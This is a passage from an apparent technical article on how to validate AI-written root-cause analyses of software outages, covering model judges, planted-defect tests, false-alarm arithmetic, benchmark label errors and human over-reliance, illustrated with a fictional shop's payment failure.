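| Full method | 13.5 | 8.4% | 3.0% |
| Full method without candidate selection | 20.9 | 15.9% | 7.8% |
| Full method without the special training | 25.7 | 20.5% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.2 | 11.1% | 3.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 17.3 | 12.3% | 4.2% |

Selection made a large difference, taking the small model from worse than the general-purpose models to better than them on average. Hammar and colleagues don't report how much Gemini 2.5 or o3 would improve with the same selection step, and newer models might need it less.

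However, the method chooses actions by their predicted usefulness, not by whether the evidence supports them. The same model proposes the actions and predicts their effects. If it wrongly diagnoses the shop's database as overloaded, it will probably predict that doubling the database ends the outage and rank that action above a rollback. The researchers recommend that, in most cases, people check the chosen actions before carrying them out.

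### Why agreement with experts is not proof of support

Researchers often grade recommendations by comparing them with what experts did. Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*, report 76% precision and 89% recall for Claude Sonnet 4 by this measure. The figures come from three time windows of a single exercise, in which one team attacked a Windows network and another defended it. The model received evidence from each window's logs and had to list the attacker's steps and recommend defences:

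| Window | What the defenders did | What the model recommended | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:30–15:35 | Revoke certificate, reset ticket key, restart login server | The same three, plus disable user and reset password | 3/5 | 3/3 |
| 15:35–15:40 | Reset ticket key, restart login server, reset password, disable user | Disable user, reset ticket key, restart login server | 3/3 | 3/3 |
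| 15:40–15:46 | Restart login server, reset password, disable user, reset ticket key | Revoke certificate, disable user, restart login server | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The ticket key is the secret the network uses to sign proof that a user has logged in. An attacker who has the key can forge that proof, so the defenders had good reason to change the key.

The recall figure depends on two scoring decisions. Cadet and colleagues didn't require a password reset if the model had recommended disabling the same account, because nobody can log in to a disabled account. Without this allowance, recall would be 3/4 in the second window and 2/4 in the third, and the average would fall from 89% to 75%. They also counted isolating the login server as equivalent to restarting it. Both interrupt an attack, but their risks differ because a restart takes the server offline only briefly, while isolation keeps it unavailable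 until somebody reconnects it.

The precision figure has the opposite problem. In the first window, the model lost two points for recommending that the defenders disable a user and reset a password. The defenders did both in the next window. The score doesn't show whether the model was wrong to recommend these steps so early or spotted the need for them before the defenders did.

The defenders protected their main target, the industrial control system, so their actions as a whole seem to have worked, but this doesn't show that each action was necessary. With only three to five actions per window, one different decision could have changed a window's score by a third.

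Agreement is even less informative when a program measures it by shared words. *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (2025) scores correctness by how many words a recommendation shares with the recorded resolution. Suppose the shop's recorded resolution was "rolled back payments to the previous release". Then "give the service 50 connections again" would score badly although it repairs the same setting, and "payments must not be rolled back to the previous release" would score well. The study also checks for impossible values and contradictory instructions, but every action from every system passed, so that check couldn't distinguish good advice from bad.

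A model can agree with experts just by naming a common remedy. If the shop's engineers had restarted payments out of habit before they found the real cause, claim 8 would have matched their actions, but nothing in the record would have supported it. Engineers may also know things that aren't in the record, so a model that disagrees with them may still be following its evidence correctly.

A team can test more directly whether the evidence supports a recommendation by altering the evidence and running the agent again. Suppose someone removes every trace of release 2.8's pool change from a copy of the record. If the agent still recommends rolling back that release, the recommendation didn't depend on the pool change.

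### Checking the shop's recommendations

Claim 7, the recommendation to double the database, is based on an overload diagnosis that the validator has already rejected. Doubling the database also wouldn't fix the small connection pool, because payments would still have five connections.

Doubling the database could still end the outage by accident. At 122 requests a second, five connections are enough if each request holds one for less than 5 / 122 seconds, or about 41 milliseconds. Each request now holds one for 50 milliseconds. If a larger database cut that to below 41, checkout would recover and the team might accept the wrong diagnosis. Such a speedup is unlikely, because a processor at 35% suggests that queries aren't waiting for computing power. The shop would also pay for the extra capacity for as long as it kept the larger database.

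Restarting the payments service (claim 8) would clear the requests waiting for a connection. But the service reads its pool size from the configuration in release 2.8, so it would start again with five connections, and the failures would return almost immediately. The restart would also interrupt payments in progress.

The record supports a different step, rolling back release 2.8, which would return the pool to 50 connections.

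| Step | Established cause? | Would it remove the cause? | Main risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the database | No | No | Cost, and a false sign of success | Unsupported |
| Restart payments | Yes, if it is meant for the pool | No, the pool stays at 5 | Interrupted payments | Unsupported |
| Roll back release 2.8 | Yes | Yes, the pool returns to 50 | Loss of other changes in 2.8 | Supported, subject to checks |

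The validator still has to check whether the rollback applies and what it could break. The previous release must be able to read any data that payments has stored since 13:58. Somebody should also find out whether release 2.8 closed a security hole that the rollback would reopen. If either check finds a problem, the team can keep 2.8 and change only the pool setting. The shop's rules may require approval for both the rollback and the setting change.

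### Testing the rollback in stages

The team can start by rolling back one running copy of payments. If the diagnosis is right, the failure rate should drop from about 18% to its usual level on that copy only. If the copy were still failing 18% of the time, the chance of 30 successful requests in a row would be only about 0.3%. But failures tend to come in bursts, so the team should watch the copy for several minutes rather than stop after 30 requests.

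The engineers should agree beforehand on what would make them stop. For example, they could put release 2.8 back if the copy hasn't improved within five minutes or if it logs a new kind of error. Most customers would be no worse off, and the team would know to reconsider the diagnosis or the fix.

If the first copy recovers, the team rolls back the rest in groups and watches the database, which will now receive the requests that used to fail. Payments will complete up to 122 requests a second instead of 100. Even if all the database's work came from payments, this would raise its CPU use from 35% to only about 43%.

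Once checkout is stable, the team can test whether the pool setting alone caused the problem by running 2.8 again on one copy with the pool set to 50. If that copy works under similar traffic, the team can return to 2.8 with the corrected setting. If it fails, something else in the release also needs fixing.

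## Testing the validators themselves

Validators make mistakes too. In the GSAR experiments, some model judges passed far more of the deliberately flawed summaries than others. A team should measure how many defective reports a validator misses and how many sound ones it flags before relying on it.

### Programs, model judges and people

| Validator | What it can check | What it tends to miss | Cost |
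|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Whether a log line, value or ticket exists, and whether a plan breaks a written rule | Paraphrases, misread evidence and weak reasoning | Engineering time at the start, then very little per report |
| Model judge | Whether a passage supports a claim, and whether the reasoning has gaps | Errors that the author model would also make | One or more model calls per report |
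| Person | All of the above, plus facts about the system that nobody wrote down | Errors in fluent text, especially under time pressure | Minutes to hours per report |

Human validators take by far the most time. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), annotators typically needed 30 to 40 minutes to find the step at which a long agent run went wrong. These were failed agent runs rather than outages, but checking a root-cause analysis against its record is similar work. The time needed also limits quality control. Of the benchmark's 1,041 runs, 747 had only one annotator, so it is unknown whether a second would have agreed.

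A program can sometimes check a fix without reading the report. In *Executable Ground Truth*, by C and Yashwanth, the agent edits the faulty source file, and a program then tries to reproduce the failure. Three of six models fixed all five incidents, while the other three fixed one each, mostly because they never finished. Five incidents are too few for firm conclusions about the models. The method tests only the fix, so a report containing an invented measurement could still pass.

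### How a model judge can go wrong

A judge model may make the same errors as the model that wrote the analysis, particularly if both are versions of the same model. If the writing model wrongly attributes a timeout in checkout to a fault in checkout, the judge may do the same and approve the claim.

Adding another judge helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each judge misses a share q of defective reports, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. Then

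P(both miss) = q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)

If two judges each miss 10% of defective reports and their misses are independent, both miss 1% of defective reports. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, both miss 5.5%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats this correlation as one of the properties researchers should measure before trusting a panel of judges.

Judges can also respond to features unrelated to the truth. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) cites research on position bias, where the order of two answers affects the verdict, and verbosity bias, where length does. It also cites a 2024 benchmark in which researchers added errors to the facts or reasoning in a text, and model judges often failed to notice. Current judges may do better, but a team can easily test its own by giving it a short, plain version and a long, polished version of the same report, with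 identical claims and evidence. If the judge's verdict on any claim changes, length or style has influenced it.

The measured reliability of model judges has varied with the task in recent studies. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, uses model judges to score whether answers are faithful to their sources. Most of its judge-based scores fell below the usual thresholds for reliability, and switching judges changed the scores more than rerunning the same one. GPT-4o Mini was comparatively strict because it required explicit support in the source and didn't accept inferences. Such a judge might reject "requests had to wait for a connection" when the log says only "pool exhausted". A judge's instructions should therefore specify how much inference is acceptable.

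Judges agreed much more in *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models comply with the norms of research integrity. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 reached the same decision on 96.3% of responses, with a kappa of 0.942. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This correction matters when most reports are sound. If two judges each approve 90% of reports at random, they will agree on 82%. An observed agreement of 90% would give a kappa of only 0.44.

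Three people also labelled 1,000 of the SciIntBench responses. Agreement was lowest on covertly worded prompts, both among the three people and between them and the judges. The high overall figure excludes missing verdicts, and Opus 4.7 returned no valid verdict for 4.5% of responses. A validator should send such cases to a person rather than let them pass. For incident diagnosis, the judge that Riddell and colleagues used had a kappa of 0.92, but this was measured on only 30 runs.

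Judges may also look better in tests than they are in use, because tests often supply a reference answer and there is none during an outage. *RAVEL* (2026) tested how well a judge could pick the better of two pieces of writing. On one task, removing the scoring rubric lowered the judge's accuracy from 92% to 72%, and removing the reference answer lowered it even more.

### Planting defects in sound reports

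Public tests are only a partial substitute for a team's own. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, listed the properties that a benchmark for such detectors should have and found that no existing one had them all. A team can build a more relevant test from its own incidents:

1. Engineers choose reports on resolved incidents and check every claim against the investigation record, so that they start with sound reports.
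2. Someone plants one defect in each of several copies and notes its kind and location.
3. Other copies stay sound as controls. They get harmless edits, such as a reworded sentence or an extra true observation, so that signs of editing don't reveal which reports are defective.
4. A second person removes telling file names, shuffles the reports and gives them to the validator without saying how many are defective.
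5. The team counts a detection only if the validator identifies the planted defect, because a flag for an unrelated reason would not help an engineer.
6. The team calculates the detection rate for each kind of defect and the false-alarm rate on the controls.

Suppose the shop has this sound report:

> Release 2.8 cut the payments pool from 50 connections to 5 at 13:58. Payments logged pool exhaustion from 14:03. The small pool caused the checkout failures (confidence 65%). I recommend rolling back release 2.8.

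The team could plant these defects:

| Kind of defect | Planted change |
|---|---|
| Invented measurement | Add "Database CPU reached 97% at 14:02" |
| Nonexistent source | Add "Incident INC-2217 had the same cause" |
| Source that doesn't support the claim | Add "Incident INC-1227 had the same cause", although that ticket is about a delivery feed |
| False order of events | Write that the team deployed release 2.8 after the pool ran out |
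| Wrong cause | Blame database overload and leave the observations unchanged |
| Unsupported recommendation | Replace the rollback with a restart of payments |

Overconfidence needs a different test because it can only be judged across many reports. The team could take 60 resolved reports, 39 of them with the right cause, and make two versions of the whole batch, one with 65% confidence stated in every report and the other with 95%. A good validator that is given the outcomes should flag only the 95% version.

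A validator's detection rate should be measured separately for each kind of defect, because an average can hide a complete failure on one kind. If half the planted defects are nonexistent tickets and half are unsupported recommendations, a validator that catches every ticket and no recommendation detects 50% overall. The test also needs enough defects of each kind to estimate these rates precisely. If a validator finds 27 of 30, its true detection rate for that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%.

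The engineers should examine every false alarm, because a control may contain a real defect that they overlooked. They should also set some reports aside for a final test. Once they have adjusted the validator to fix its mistakes on a set of reports, its results on that set will overstate how well it works. HALLMARK's best result is only an upper bound for this reason.

### Why planted defects can be easier to find

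A planted defect often clashes with the text around it. In the sound report above, a CPU reading of 97% would stand out because nothing else suggests a database problem. In the original fictional report, the same reading supports both the stated cause and the recommended fix, so the report seems consistent.

People who plant defects to test a validator choose kinds they already know, and the validator's designers have probably prepared for the same ones. Natural defects may be more common in analyses of difficult incidents with incomplete logs, which are also harder for the validator to check. A capable model may have corrected the errors it could recognize in its own analysis, leaving those that a similar model is likely to miss as a judge. False-alarm rates can also differ between real and generated material. In CiteAudit, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged far more references from real manuscripts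 than from the generated set.

Introducing a planted defect during the investigation can make it more realistic. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of failed agent runs made this way. Its developers inject an error into a successful run and keep the result only if the run then fails. A team could similarly show its agent a CPU reading of 97% and keep the true reading, 35%, for the validator. The agent would then write its whole report around the false reading. The error would still be artificial, but it wouldn't look like a sentence added afterwards.

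The team also needs some natural defects, which two engineers can find by separately reviewing a random sample of real reports. Suppose one finds 20 defects, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. If the engineers' chances of finding a defect are independent, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25 different defects, so about five remain. If both tend to miss the same subtle errors, the true number is higher. The team can check the validator's detection rate on planted defects against its rate on these 25.

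### How many flags are right?

Even a good validator can produce mostly false alarms if few reports are defective. Suppose a validator catches 90% of defective reports and flags 5% of sound ones. For 1,000 reports, the results depend on how many are defective:

| Share defective | Defective reports flagged | Sound reports flagged | All flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
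| 10% | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 135 | 67% |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | about 50 of 990 | about 59 | 15% |

In general, if p is the share of defective reports, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

If an engineer spends 35 minutes on each flag, the middle of the range in *LongRCA Bench*, finding one defective report takes about 53 minutes in the first case and nearly four hours in the second.

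When defects are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of flags that are correct much more than improving detection does. If 1% of reports are defective, perfect detection would raise that share only from 15% to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%.

The test therefore needs many sound reports as controls. If the validator flags 5 of 100 sound reports, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between 2% and 11%. If 1% of live reports are defective, between about 8% and 30% of its flags could be correct. The share of correct flags in the test doesn't predict the share in live use, because the test may contain a much larger proportion of defective reports. If half the test reports were defective, 95% of this validator's flags would be correct.

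False alarms also accumulate across claims. A validator that wrongly flags 1% of true claims will flag about 8% of sound reports with eight claims each, if its errors are independent.

The team can use the same rates to estimate how many of its live reports are defective:

p = (share of reports flagged − f) / (d − f)

Suppose a validator caught 90% of defective reports in the test and wrongly flagged 5% of sound ones. If it flags 13.5% of live reports, the estimated share that are defective is (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 10%. But if it catches only 60% of natural defects, the true share is about 15%.

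### When judges agree on a wrong answer

All of these rates depend on knowing which reports are defective. To decide this, researchers often use several model judges and treat agreement among them as a sign that the answer is right.

For ReCast's training data, Jin and colleagues collected 1,496 failed runs in which agents searched the web and answered questions. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each named the step that caused the failure. The researchers accepted any step that at least two of the models named and reviewed the other runs by hand.

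The table compares the votes with what three independent judges would produce if each were right 80% of the time and wrong answers never matched:

| Vote | ReCast | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 766 (51%) | 51% |
| Two of three | 346 (23%) | 38% |
| Manual review needed | 384 (26%) | 10% |

The unanimous shares match, but ReCast has far more runs without a majority. Its judges seem to have agreed readily on some runs and hardly at all on others. They may have agreed on some runs because those were easier, or because a prominent mistake misled all three judges, and the vote counts don't show which.

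In the shop example, three judges might all wrongly blame the checkout service because the alert fired there. A manual review that covers only cases where the judges disagree would miss this error.

ReCast defines the root cause as the earliest step whose correction, followed by a rerun from that point, would turn the failure into a success. However, its labelling procedure relies on judges and reviewers to identify this step, not on reruns. Reruns would be a better check, so a team that labels data this way should rerun a random sample of the unanimous cases with the blamed step corrected. Even if all the reruns in a sample of 100 cases succeeded, up to about 3% of the unanimous labels could still be wrong.

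The voting rule also affects how common a problem seems. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) used three models to classify 1,339 AI incident reports by whether they involved over-reliance on AI. It counted a case only if all three models flagged it, which gave 147 cases, or 11%. This rule treats every disagreement as a no, so the true share may be higher, and a majority rule would have counted at least as many cases.

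Expert labels are more expensive than a vote, but experts can use information that a vote lacks. For the AIOps2025 data in *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis*, three engineers separately checked the evidence for each fault, and a senior engineer settled their disagreements. The researchers also injected each fault several times before accepting it, so that the labels describe what an expert should see in the data rather than just the command that caused the fault.

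### Causes that the data cannot show

If researchers inject a fault that leaves no trace in the telemetry, the reference answer is true, but an agent can reach it only by guessing.

Traversal, a company that sells a diagnostic agent, makes this objection to OpenRCA. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* gives three examples from the Bank data:

- The labelled cause is high memory use on a database, but memory was at about 98% before, during and after the fault.
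- The labelled server has a full disk, but 13 components show anomalies, and many of them show more than the labelled one.
- The labelled component behaves almost exactly like its neighbour, and its response time even improves during the incident.

Traversal has a commercial reason to criticize a benchmark that it says can't measure its product's strengths, and three examples don't show how common the problem is.

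*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) screened 542 cases from eight public collections, including OpenRCA, and kept 348. It rejected 56, about 10%, because neither a model judge nor an automatic check found any evidence of the fault, and another 69 because the supposedly healthy period before the fault wasn't healthy. The screening may have missed subtle evidence. The 10% covers all eight collections together, so it isn't an estimate for OpenRCA. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) injected its own faults and found that only 25 of 31 fault types consistently made the service worse for users.

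An audit by Gopal and Krishnan doesn't contradict Traversal's results, though it seems to. It covered a different part of OpenRCA, and Gopal and Krishnan call their counts upper bounds. In one half of OpenRCA's Market data, the labelled component had abnormal measurements in 69 of 70 cases, and in 65 of them an abnormal measurement fell within a minute of the labelled time. But an anomaly in the right component doesn't show that an investigator could have singled out that component. In Traversal's full-disk case, for example, 12 other components also had anomalies.

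Experts can disagree about what the evidence shows even when they know the answer. Gopal and Krishnan asked two engineers whether failed diagnoses resulted from poor reasoning or from missing evidence. On a sample of 30 items, the engineers' kappa was 0.625 with each other, and 0.704 and 0.920 with the auditing model, GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2 was auditing diagnoses it had produced itself.

Other reference answers are too easy to find. According to *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (2026), the labelled cause in some ITBench cases is the fault-injection tool's entry, which the agent can see in the evidence. An agent could get these cases right by looking for the tool. Bi and colleagues removed such traces from their cases.

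Errors in a benchmark's reference answers can lower a careful validator's score. Suppose a benchmark counts 100 reports as sound because they name the labelled cause, but in 10 of them the data can't support that cause. A perfect validator would flag those 10 and be given a false-alarm rate of 10%. Test sets should therefore accept "the data do not show the cause" as a correct answer where it applies.

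### How people review AI answers

Most experiments on how people review AI output come from fields other than incident response, so they are only a rough guide to how engineers behave during an outage.

People sometimes accept wrong output (over-reliance) or doubt correct output (under-reliance). Both errors were common in *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study in which people answered questions with the help of an AI assistant. In one comparison, the rates were 35% to 37% for over-reliance and 41% to 42% for under-reliance. People who regularly used AI to check facts had about the same over-reliance rate (30.1%) as those who did so only sometimes (29.9%).

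Sound output can be harder to judge than flawed output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts and were more accurate on the tasks with errors. A test with only flawed output would have missed their tendency to doubt good work. Participants may also look for errors more eagerly in an experiment than they would at work.

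Explanations don't reliably reduce over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier studies in which explanations increased it, and one in which they reduced it because checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. It also cites a review of medical decision aids, which found that wrong advice led clinicians into errors, and that this effect depended partly on how the advice was presented and how much effort it took to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while clickable sources had a more balanced effect. For a root-cause analysis, these results suggest linking each claim to the saved log line rather than adding another paragraph of reasoning. The links help only if they lead to real evidence and the reviewer opens them.

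There is less evidence on displayed confidence. The complaints about the ARGUS confidence label were engineers' opinions, not a measured effect on their decisions.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer has reduced over-reliance in other fields. At the shop, an engineer could spend two minutes with the alert and the list of recent changes, and write down "release 2.8?" before opening the report. The engineer would then already have another possible cause to compare with the report's claim of database overload. However, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* notes that such measures often make tools less usable and less pleasant.

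Experience with colleagues' mistakes may not prepare engineers for the mistakes agents make. Hochstein (2026) argues in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that agents fail differently from people, which makes their behaviour harder to reason about. He offers no data, but the idea is plausible. An engineer who reports a CPU reading of 97% has usually looked at a graph, so a reviewer used to such reports may not think to check whether an agent invented the reading.

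A team can test its own reviewers with the planted reports. It randomly assigns engineers to see a report with or without the stated confidence, or with or without links to the evidence, and gives no engineer two versions of the same report. It records how many defects they find, how many sound claims they reject and how long they take, because a version that helps engineers find more defects may do so only by slowing them down. Some sessions should have a realistic time limit, since engineers who find the false CPU reading in half an hour might miss it in the five minutes they have during an outage.
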